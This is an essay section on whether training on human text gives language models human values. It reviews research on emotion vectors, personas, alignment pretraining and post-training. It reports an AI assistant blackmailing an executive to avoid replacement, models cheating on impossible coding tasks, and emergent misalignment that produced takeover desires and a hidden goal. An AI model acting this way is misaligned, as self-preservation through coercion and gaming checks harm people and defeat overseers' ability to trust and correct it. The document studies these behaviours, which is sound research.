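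Douglas and colleagues describe a related failure, in which a model acts as if somebody less reliable will make its later choices. In their card game, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses. Players who choose at random and start with a diamond get three diamonds only a quarter of the time, so two-thirds of the winners in the record started with a heart. A model told to play like a winner will usually start with a heart too, although it would have won every game it started with a diamond. A model that imitates how people make promises might similarly avoid commitments it would have kept, because the people in its data often broke theirs.

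### The actress and the drunks

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of an actress to discuss what goes on inside a model while it imitates people. The actress studies the drunks in one bar until she can predict each of them, but she stays sober. Their argument has four premises.

1. A model learns to predict many particular people, not to behave like an average person. The actress has to know what Alice will say and how it differs from what Carol will say.
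2. Being in a state can get in the way of predicting people who are in it. If the actress got drunk, she might confuse Alice with Carol. Someone who kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would learn not to make her drunk.
3. People can predict an angry friend by letting part of themselves get angry, but this works because the two have the same basic kind of brain. A model starts out with nothing like a human mind to use as a template.
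4. Acting out a prediction does not put the actor into the state. If the actress says aloud what she expects Alice to say, she is still sober.

They conclude that a model's kind words are not good evidence that the model is kind, and that anyone who thinks otherwise needs a further argument. In their view, even an AI trained only on kind things people have said would be performing.

Drunkenness suits Yudkowsky and Soares's argument because it damages the ability to predict. Kindness doesn't, so a kind actress can study drunks as well as a cruel one. Because pretraining involves predicting many different people, it would penalise a kindness that affected every prediction, for instance by making a torturer in a novel speak gently. But it would not penalise a mechanism that made the model act kindly only while it was producing a kind character.

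Their claim about templates is also less certain than it looks. A model with random weights has no human mind to use as a template, but training might build mechanisms in it that do some of what anger does in a person. Yudkowsky and Soares think prediction usually works some other way, and that even simulating a person in detail wouldn't turn the predictor into that person. Researchers can check whether such a mechanism exists and whether it affects what the model does.

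The actress also had a personality before she went to the bar, and she keeps it afterwards. A model has no earlier personality, because its weights start out random and everything they come to contain is a result of training. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the thing behind the mask as unknown and not very human-like. That could well be right, but comparing it to an actress makes it easy to assume that it has wishes of its own.

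Acting out a prediction matters more when the role almost never ends, as with a model's assistant persona. An actress who played a nurse on a real ward for years without a break would give real injections. Similarly, if the mechanism that predicts what an honest assistant would do also chooses what the model does, in both new and familiar situations, then the model has an honest disposition in every sense that matters to the people dealing with it. The patients would still want to know whether the actress might drop the role when it became inconvenient, which depends on whether she wants anything the nurse doesn't.

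### What happens inside a model that acts desperate

The best evidence on whether a character's states drive the model's behaviour comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. They asked it to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, then recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token, while it read the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activations and subtracted the average across all emotions to get a pattern called an emotion vector. Researchers can artificially strengthen this pattern by adding a multiple of the vector to the activations, which they call steering.

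In one experiment, the model chose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, which included being trusted with something important and helping to defraud old people. Sofroniew and colleagues turned the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 50% chance of being chosen over another would then have a chance of about 77% with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering.

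They also used a test in which the model plays an email assistant called Alex and learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of trials. Steering towards "desperate" or away from "calm" raised the rate, and steering in the opposite directions lowered it. The released model rarely uses blackmail here, partly because it often recognises that it is being tested.

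Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance. It traces the model's emotion vectors to pretraining and reports that post-training changed when they became active. On programming tasks that the model could complete only by cheating, steering towards "desperate" made cheating more common. In some cases the model's reasoning stayed calm and methodical as it cheated, so the vector does more than add emotional words to the output.

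These results count against the idea that an imitated emotion is only superficial. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that a model which imitates Alice's anger won't be "actually angry". If they mean that it feels nothing, the experiments can't contradict them, and Anthropic makes no claim about whether the model feels anything. But alignment researchers mainly need to know what a desperate character will do, and in these experiments the representation of desperation changed what the character did.

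Other findings fit the comparison with an actress better. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, and the same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and people in stories. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a pattern that tracked a character's mood throughout a conversation, even when it wasn't showing. They found one that worked on their own test dialogues, but they didn't trust it because on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content. A model may retrieve the character's mood from the earlier text when needed, somewhat as an actress checks the script.

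This doesn't rule out lasting dispositions. A generous man is still generous while he is asleep or thinking about football, because his generosity lies in how he responds when someone needs help. A model could have a value in the same way if the right response reliably occurred in the right situations. For example, the "angry" vector became active when a user asked for help in getting young, poor gamblers to spend more. But this is a single case found by searching for strong activations, and showing a stable value would require testing many varied situations.

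Steering can also mislead, because strengthening a pattern may change behaviour that the pattern does not normally cause. The fall in blackmail after researchers weakened "desperate" is better evidence that the pattern normally plays a role. Reading information out of a model is weaker evidence still. In a simple grid world, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that models could hold the information a task required and still act badly. Editing the models' written reasoning strongly redirected their choices, while editing a hidden representation that predicted how decisive they were had much less effect.

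Work on other models supports part of the result. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found emotion vectors in nine models from five families. Steering changed the output at every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters, but also produced odd effects such as stray Chinese text. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) shifted the emotional tone of text in several languages, though less reliably in Hindi. Changing the tone of a passage is much easier than changing a decision about blackmail, so these studies confirm that the representations are common but don't show that they govern moral choices.

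### Having something at stake

In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) reject the assumption, seemingly shared by both sides of the dispute about the actress, that text contains human language and a model could learn it by prediction. They work in the enactive tradition of cognitive science, which treats language as something people do together. On this view, a transcript is only a trace that a conversation leaves behind.

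Birhane and McGann think language use requires a body, participation with others, and precariousness, meaning that a living thing is always at risk of falling apart and has to act to keep going. A person who gets hungry has reasons to deal with other people to get food, and their customs about meals in turn affect when she gets hungry. When she speaks, she responds to somebody and changes the situation they are both in. Birhane and McGann consider playing with a baby who can't yet talk a better minimal case of language than producing grammatical sentences without a body. They argue that language models lack all three requirements and can't be linguistic agents in the way people are.

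One example is algospeak, the coded vocabulary that people use online to get past automated moderation. People write "unalive" instead of "kill" because a platform may otherwise hide their posts. A model can learn the word and when people use it, but during pretraining it has no posts that a platform could hide.

Some of their argument is out of date. They illustrate it with a ChatGPT conversation from April 2023 that lost its thread, and they claim that models can't help anyone understand the real world because nothing connects the models' text to it. Current models carry out long tasks with software tools and correct themselves when a program fails, which is a kind of participation, though without a body. Even if a system isn't a linguistic agent in their sense, it could still treat people well or badly.

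Their point about stakes is harder to dismiss. A child learns what a promise is partly by being hurt when someone breaks one and by losing a friend when she breaks one herself. During pretraining, a model is trained on many reports of such losses but has none of its own. If human values depend on having something to lose, then text conveys people's conclusions but not what made them care.

Giving an AI more to lose might not make it safer, since an AI that had to struggle to keep going would have its own reason to resist being switched off. But a model without a body can still act as if it had such a reason. Alex, an email assistant, had no hunger or family and would not die when the company replaced it, yet the model sometimes chose blackmail. It did so more often when researchers strengthened a representation of desperation that it had first learned from the writing of people who could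 die.

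## What the text says about AI, and attempts to change what models read

When a father tells his daughter that people in their family keep their promises, she understands that this includes her. Adults treat a child as one of their own kind, so she applies to herself most of what she hears about how people should behave. A language model's training text is mostly by and about humans, but some of it is about AI, including chat logs, safety research, forecasts of disaster and novels about murderous computers. Post-training then trains the model to respond as an AI.

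This complicates the premise that models and people learn from the same environment. A corpus could contain every moral lesson a child gets and still have little effect on an AI assistant if the model learned those lessons only as facts about humans.

In practice, models seem to draw on both kinds of text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give examples from Claude, the assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the human craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. But when researchers wrote the start of a private thought in which Claude Opus 4 was hiding a secret goal, the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, which is familiar from stories about AI takeover.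 Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this.

Describing a behavior in training text can change what a model does. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although the training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. An essay predicting that AIs will deceive their makers might therefore change how a model behaves, as well as teach it what the essayist thinks.

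*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that the chatbots in a corpus mostly behave well, but experts writing about them focus on how easily users can get them to break their rules. Writing about superintelligent AI focuses on misalignment. At the start of post-training, a model could therefore take "AI assistant" to mean a character that behaves well or one that only pretends to. The paper predicts that evidence about existing systems will outweigh the speculation as long as each generation resembles the last. This is less reassuring for a system far more capable than its predecessors, because everything written about such systems is speculation.

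### Many characters and one assistant

Marks and colleagues explain these observations with the persona selection model. On this account, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, because it has to predict the words of real people, fictional villains and chatbots. Post-training then selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. They don't claim the idea is original, and they cite earlier work by Andreas and the pseudonymous writer Janus, both from 2022. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a forum introduction to the subject, recommends Janus's *Simulators* and nostalgebraist's *the void*.

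The account can explain a surprising result called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it began to express desires to harm people or take over the world. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns to be a bully if adults praise him for bullying, but learns to act if they praise him for playing a bully in the school play.

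In its strictest form, the account treats post-training as Bayesian updating about which character is speaking. If *c* is a character, *x* a request and *y* the answer used in training, then

P(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, *c*) P(*c*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a base model gives a probability of 70% to a careful programmer, 25% to a careless one and 5% to a malicious one, and that they would leave a certain security hole in their code 1%, 20% and 80% of the time, respectively. After one answer containing the hole, the probabilities are about 7%, 52% and 41%, so the malicious programmer has risen from 5% to 41%. If the user had asked for the hole and all three would have supplied it equally often, the probabilities would not change. Marks and colleagues think this strict form is probably somewhat too strong.

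Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. The Assistant lies close to helpful human professionals along this direction. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent such professionals. This is good evidence that post-training reuses characters from pretraining, though Marks and colleagues warn that reused representations may be easier for researchers to find than new ones.

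If the account is right, assistants should be human-like in their intentions. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the idea, goes further, saying the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that isn't human-like. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. They attribute most inhuman mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", to limited ability, since an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a character who does. That explanation is plausible for spelling, but if any strange behaviour can count as a failed attempt at a human-like character, it is hard to say what would refute the account.

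This account supports the middle conclusion of the argument from human data, that human text brings an AI's values closer to human ones than they would otherwise be. It does not support the strong conclusion, because it implies only that the Assistant will resemble somebody in the text, and people have written about poisoners and tyrants as well as nurses. A close resemblance would even be unwelcome in some ways. Hardly any human or fictional character is comfortable with being switched off or altered, so Marks and colleagues want developers to write new characters who are.

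Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. On one view, the model is a shoggoth, an alien creature with goals of its own that wears the Assistant as a mask. On the opposite view, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. Between these views, the model might have a simple mechanism that learns which character to present. For example, it might switch between characters to keep users talking, even though none of the characters has that aim. Marks and colleagues did not find that explaining behaviour through the Assistant became less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they think it could become less useful in future.

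### Adding and removing text about AI

Researchers began changing pretraining text to influence models' behaviour before anyone focused on how that text described AI. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues controlled the kind of text a model produced by labelling its pretraining documents according to how well they fitted human preferences, so that the model could learn to write differently depending on the label.

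Tice and colleagues tested the effect of text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on roughly 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they replaced documents about AI and about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which made up about 9% of the data, with other documents. They trained further models on ordinary text plus documents written by other language models, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either well or badly. These documents were written as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film summaries, and made up about 1% of the training text.

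The test had 4,174 questions with two possible answers. One question asks the model to imagine designing its own successor, which it could make loyal to the developers' stated goals or, secretly, to its own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions. Tice and colleagues held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would generalise. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer.

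| Training text | Base model, covered questions | Base model, held-back questions | After post-training, covered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Badly behaved AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Badly behaved AIs added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Well-behaved AIs added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

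"At the end" means in one billion extra tokens after the rest of pretraining, half of them synthetic. Post-training was the same for every model and included safety examples. The documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, even on questions they didn't cover. The effect mostly persisted through post-training, and it also persisted through further training on harmless material.

The case against ordinary web text is weaker. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the model that scored 45% may have done so because it hardly understood the questions rather than because it had a bad character. It also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position, which pushes the score towards 50% when researchers average over both orders. After post-training, removing text about AI changed the score by only four percentage points. OLMo 3 7B, a public model of similar size but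 greater ability, scored 15% without any of the added documents.

After post-training, the effect of stories about badly behaved AIs depended on when they appeared in the training data. The model did worse than the one trained on ordinary text only when the stories came at the end, and did better when they were present throughout. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it. Marks and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that more descriptions of malign AI lead to a more malign assistant, which the table only partly supports.

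The test also closely resembled the documents. Each covered question had about 2,800 matching documents on each side, and even the held-back questions asked for the same kind of choice. When Tice and colleagues used ordinary fiction about admirable AIs, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, the results were much weaker. General personality scores also barely changed. So the models may have learned what an AI is supposed to do in one kind of dilemma without acquiring much of a character.

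OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested this with the same documents and a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another on the same amount about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then learned to solve mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, without any safety training. On the multiple-choice questions they ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. But on tests of secret rule-breaking and cheating at impossible coding tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly. On conversational tests, the first two copies behaved at least as well as the third, and on one test the documents about badly behaved AIs helped more than those about well-behaved ones.

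OpenAI's result is the best evidence against treating the 9% figure as a measure of acquired values. But OpenAI tested one set of documents and added them only after ordinary pretraining, so the result doesn't show that text about AI never matters. Geodesic Research, which ran the original experiment, has since made it a central question whether such effects last through long training on difficult tasks.

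Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in invented scenarios. They concluded that safety training had not covered such situations, so the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude.

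Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that live up to it. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement in alignment lasted through reinforcement learning. The stories were not about blackmail, so the result is harder to attribute to practice on the test. They may have worked better than the rewritten *Huckleberry Finn* because the model was more capable, or because the documents explained a whole character and its reasons. The blackmail test is itself fiction, though, and a model trained on more stories about decent AIs will predict that the AI in this one behaves decently too.

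Young reports a further experiment in which he and his collaborators trained a model with 120 billion parameters on documents that described AIs as misaligned in one special mode, marked by a new token, and aligned otherwise. The misalignment generalised selectively to that mode. A model's behaviour may depend on whether the text specifies which AIs it describes, whereas a child who reads that wolves eat people doesn't need to be told that this applies only to wolves.

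### Raising a model

In *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), Aydin, Cyron and colleagues propose a much larger change. They object that developers now build a model's abilities first and add values afterwards, and want the whole training corpus to resemble the experience of one growing individual.

Aydin and colleagues propose adding a first-person narrator to a model's training text. The text of *Moby Dick*, for example, would begin with somebody saying "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*", and the same "I" would appear throughout the corpus. This narrator would read about a scientist who falsified data, reflect on how one lie required more lies, and talk to teachers, friends and family. The material would include values from the first token and go from simple to complex, starting with definitions of honesty, moving on to historical cases of corruption, and reaching hard dilemmas in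 medicine and law much later. Since nobody could rewrite a corpus of this size by hand, they suggest that an existing model do it.

This would make the model's input more like a child's in several ways, but it wouldn't change the training signal, because the social scenes are scripted dialogues that the model learns to predict. In Aydin and colleagues' sample scene, a grandfather says, "If you're kind to others, they'll be kind to you." This is a selfish reason for kindness, and it doesn't apply to people who can't return the favour.

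The rewriting also complicates the argument from human data. Another model would produce the rewritten text, and that model's values came largely from post-training. The corpus might resemble what a child experiences more closely but contain less human writing.

Several of the same researchers have tested part of the proposal. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), they had a language model write short moral reflections on documents, as if pausing partway through reading. When a document raised no moral concerns, one brief sentence was enough. In an earlier forum report on the project, Minder, Moskvoretskii, Singhal and colleagues (2026) described training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a 100-billion-token corpus. They added reflections to 10% of the documents, half of them harmful and half benign. Before each reflection, they put the marker that would later open the assistant's turn.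 The figures below come from that report and are preliminary. The group released the full paper, with larger models, in August 2026.

After post-training, known tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests worked 1.7% of the time on the model trained with the reflections, 63% less often than on a model trained without them. First-person reflections worked better than third-person ones, which supports Aydin and colleagues' view that the "I" is important. In another test, Minder and colleagues removed every mention of one article of the model's written principles from post-training. The model still cited the missing article in 4% to 41% of relevant answers, depending on the article, which it can only have learned to do in pretraining. This test measured how often the model cited a principle, which is easier than following it.

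The evidence that values must come first is weaker. Models trained with reflections from the first token appeared to do better than models that got them only at a late stage, but a commenter pointed out that the difference might be noise, and Minder and colleagues agreed that their safety tests left little room for improvement. They have not tested the graded order or the family scenes, and 90% of their documents had no reflections. The reflections were first-person comments on an ordinary corpus, so the training was very different from a childhood.

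The benefit also depended on the marker used for the assistant's turn. When Minder and colleagues used a different marker in post-training, the benefit disappeared, and the model was slightly less safe than one without the reflections. The values had become tied to whoever speaks after a certain marker, whereas a girl whose parents taught her honesty doesn't become a liar when her school calls her by her surname.

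### Whether a kind model would be performing

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a corpus that contains every kind thing people have ever said and nothing else. As far as they knew in late 2024, nobody had trained a model on one. They accept that such a model might express beautiful sentiments and even make them cry, but they write that "It wouldn't be real." In their view, the model would have learned to produce the words of kind people without being kind itself, like their actress among the drunks. Aydin and colleagues, by contrast, hope that a corpus full of good values would produce a model that couldn't function without those values.

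None of the experiments so far tests this. Minder and colleagues kept the toxic text and added comments to it, and found that removing harmful documents didn't make models safer. A model that had seen only kind remarks might not recognise a swindle when asked to help with one. So the kind corpus would probably have to include cruelty, with a kind person's response to it.

Part of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is that the model wouldn't be working towards good outcomes, and this can be tested. Both views predict the same gentle answers in ordinary conversation, so the test has to distinguish saying kind things from bringing about what a kind person would want.

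Existing results partly support both sides. The effects of changing Claude's name and the assistant's marker suggest that good behaviour can be tied to one character and disappear when the cues for that character are removed, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect of a mask. However, the behaviour that replaced it looked like that of an ordinary model or a stock AI from fiction, and neither is evidence of a hidden agent with its own plans.

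Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide whether the model will calculate a probability with dice (heads) or help poison a city's water (tails). The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variations, it consistently leaned towards the task it preferred, while its base model stayed near 50% for each. The Assistant's preference was therefore affecting text that belonged to the user. If the underlying model is something separate that plays the Assistant, it seems to share the Assistant's preferences. But a general aversion to harmful text would have the same effect, and researchers could check this by offering two harmless tasks, one of which the model likes better.

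Researchers could test the kind-utterances claim directly by giving the model a task. Suppose it sends an old man friendly reminders to take his pills, but its schedule has the wrong dose. Correcting the schedule means sending his doctor an awkward message, and nothing in the corpus describes such a case. Researchers would first ask the model about the schedule separately, to make sure it can spot the error. If it can, but keeps sending affectionate reminders with the wrong dose, and does the same in many similar cases, then Yudkowsky and Soares are right that its kindness is a performance. If it usually corrects the schedule, and still does so under another name and after training on tasks that reward neglect, then its kindness affects what it does as well as what it says. Yudkowsky and Soares could still reply that a clever enough performer would also correct the schedule while waiting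 for a better opportunity. To answer that, researchers would have to look inside the model for a second aim.

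## Training that comes after the internet text

The second premise of the argument from human data is that models and people learn from much the same environment, and "environment" here usually means internet text. The assistants people use in 2026 have learned from much more, including text written by other models and the example answers, preference judgments and scored tasks used in post-training. The premise might still hold if these later stages have counterparts in human life, and the obvious candidates are instruction, approval and work for pay.

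### Instruction, approval and pay

Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) describe it in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* as a phase that mixes ordinary web text with more specialised material, such as code, mathematics, or requests paired with answers. The model is still trained to predict the next token, so this stage is close to plain reading, and its effects are quite specific. In their experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model, midtraining on a mixture with 20% code cut the model's loss on Python after fine-tuning from 2.17 to 1.89. Mixtures with mathematics or general instructions did not change the loss on Python.

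Midtraining text can also be about the model itself. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes giving Gemini 3 Flash chosen traits by training it first on documents saying that Gemini has those traits, and then on invented chats in which it shows them. Parents do something similar when they tell a girl how patient she is with her brother, but she can remember whether she was patient, while the documents describe conduct that hasn't happened yet.

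Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. For a request *x* and an example answer *y*, training reduces −log π(*y* | *x*), where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to that answer. This is the same loss as in pretraining, but it counts only the assistant's words, so the model is no longer trained to predict text from every kind of writer.

The human counterpart of fine-tuning is instruction, as when a new clerk reads a folder of good replies to customers. She can tell that the replies are meant to teach her the refund policy, and that the exclamation marks are just her predecessor's habit. Fine-tuning raises the probability of everything in each example answer, including any opinions that nobody meant to teach.

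The next stage uses comparisons. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* explains that many things are easy for people to judge but hard to define with a formula, such as which of two backflips is better. For an assistant, a person or another model chooses the better of two answers. In PPO, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. They then reward the assistant for answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, works without a reward model by making the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

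A rater's preference resembles approval, but a child gets approval from people she depends on and will see again, whereas a rater compares two drafts and moves on. The reward model is even further removed from a child's experience of approval. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it "just a vibe check" in a 2024 remark that the programmer Simon Willison reposted. He said that it scores what raters tend to like, and that a model learns to game it if training goes on too long. Children also learn to flatter adults, but adults eventually notice, while a fixed reward model keeps scoring the same way. The reward model also scores only the finished answer, whereas the approval drive that Byrnes describes in people also responds to their private thoughts.

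Developers also have the model work on tasks that a program can score, such as fixing a bug so that the tests pass. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and training favours the attempts that scored better than the others. If all the attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from that task. In agent tasks, the model runs programs and reads their output, so its actions affect what it sees next, unlike in pretraining.

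Work for pay, especially piecework, is the nearest human counterpart to training on a score. But a worker wants wages for what they buy, and she can dislike the job and still be the same person at home. A model can't buy anything with its score, which training uses to change the model's weights, making it more like a model that would have scored higher. The comparison would be exact only if piecework also changed workers' characters according to their output.

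### Where a model's opinions come from

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed the opinions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training, starting from base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At regular intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion and immigration. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and found 92% agreement.

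Supervised fine-tuning had a large effect early in training. When Bhatia and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a dataset of real people's conversations with a chatbot, the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and was already near its peak after 9% of the training. With Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers written by a model, neutrality rose by only 0.01, while support for immigration rose by 0.15. This difference matches the data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. The developers of these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, but training on them also changed the opinions the models expressed.

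Training on two popular sets of preference judgments then changed the opinions less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers mostly took the same side and differed in length, tone or style. The mathematics of DPO shows why this matters. DPO tries to increase the difference

log [π(*y*₁ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₁ | *x*)] − log [π(*y*₂ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₂ | *x*)]

where *y*₁ is the chosen answer, *y*₂ is the rejected one, and π₀ is the model before this stage. The probability of an answer is the probability of taking a side multiplied by the probability of the wording given that side. If both answers take the same side, the probability of that side appears in both terms and cancels out, so training has no direct reason to change it.

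To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues generated one supportive and one opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they always marked the supportive answer as better, DPO moved the small Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53, and a variant called SimPO moved it by 0.15. PPO did not move it, probably because its penalty kept the model close to where it started.

The paper's claim that ordinary preference training causes "minimal to no" drift is a little too strong. On climate change, SimPO raised support by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20, even with the ordinary data. Both changes are larger than Alpaca's effect on answers about immigration. All of these figures measure opinions in answers, which may not reflect a lasting disposition.

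Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) found something similar in much larger models. It compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two kinds behaved much alike on alignment dilemmas, harmful requests, and a programming task where the model could cheat. Fine-tuning can pass on habits that are hard to see in the examples, so it may contribute to cheating that one might have expected to come mainly from training on scores. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* reports that removing examples of a bad trait from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly.

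In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly controlled the opinions in the data. They started with American survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, most often gave different answers. They used 200 questions for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. For each pair of groups they built 11 datasets, in which the share of examples with the first group's answer ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. They trained three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B) on these datasets in five ways: supervised fine-tuning alone, or supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order.

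The model's agreement with the first group is *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of questions on which it agrees with each group's usual answer. On questions that the training covered, all five methods exaggerated the balance of opinion in the data, so a modest majority became a larger one in the model. The exaggeration remained when Liu and colleagues used the model's full probabilities instead of only its most likely choice. Recording only that choice can itself create exaggeration, because a model that gives the more common answer a probability of 0.7 is then counted as giving that answer every time.

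The methods that ended with GRPO exaggerated least. Letting the model reason before answering brought its rate of agreement close to the proportions in the data. On questions outside the training, opinions shifted in the same direction, but less.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, was the easiest way to undo a preference. Liu and colleagues prepared 11 Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data brought all of them to the middle. With DPO, balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed data with a clear majority of opposing opinions. Some models that went through GRPO could not be balanced with any of the 11 data mixtures.

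Earlier training also had effects that didn't show up in the final score. In one test, the prompt told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. Models that had given Democratic answers since the first stage of training switched 14% of them, compared with 39% for models that were neutral at first and became Democratic later. Something like this may be true of people who change their politics in middle age.

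Liu and colleagues also found that models can pass on opinions in a way that has no obvious human counterpart. They had partisan Llama models answer common-sense puzzles, exam questions and school mathematics problems, 5,000 of each, and then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models' opinions shifted towards those of the partisan models, whichever models and subject they used. A child doesn't learn a tutor's views on gun control from his answers to mathematics problems. Developers often train models on other models' answers, so a model can pick up opinions from text in which no person would notice any.

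### When a model gives way

A model's opinions matter less if it drops them as soon as someone disagrees. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied this in 741 checkpoints, or saved copies, of 30 model lineages, from early pretraining to release. In each trial, the model reads a short first-person story. In one, the narrator bakes peanut cookies for a friend they know has a deadly nut allergy. The researchers supply the model's first verdict, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and a user then disagrees or makes a neutral remark. They measure yielding by how much more likely the model is to abandon the verdict after the disagreement than after the neutral remark.

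Most of the lineages already tended to yield to a stated opinion before post-training, although people usually blame this habit on training for approval. In OLMo-3 7B, yielding rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when the developers introduced midtraining data that included instructions. Across the 29 lineages where Huang and Cai could compare the base model with the released one, later training typically raised or lowered yielding by about 0.11.

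Post-training had far more influence on which stories a model gave way on. Huang and Cai measured the effect of disagreement on each of 240 stories and asked how well an earlier checkpoint's pattern predicted the released model's. Some verdicts are unstable even when nobody objects, so they first predicted the released model's pattern from the checkpoint's answers without pressure. Then they added the checkpoint's own pattern of yielding and calculated

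*I* = 1 − (error with the pattern) / (error without it)

where the errors are sums of squares on stories they had held back. *I* is 0 if the earlier pattern adds nothing and 1 for the released model itself. For base models the median was 0.03 and the highest value was 0.31. It was between 0.39 and 0.89 after supervised fine-tuning in the OLMo-3 and Tülu-3 families. After DPO it was generally between 0.78 and 0.97, although OLMo-2 32B formed most of its pattern later, during reinforcement learning.

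Two models can therefore start from the same weights and end up firm about different things. Hermes-3 and Meta's own assistant were both trained from the Llama-3.1 8B base model. In the story about the cookies, disagreement raised the probability of dropping the verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 for Hermes-3 and from 0.49 to 0.60 for Meta's assistant. Because both started from the same weights, the differences between them must come from their later training.

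This counts against relying on human text alone, because part of having a value is knowing when to stand by it. But 240 stories with one-word verdicts are a narrow test. The developers also changed the data, method and length of training at the same time, so Huang and Cai can't say which change produced the pattern.

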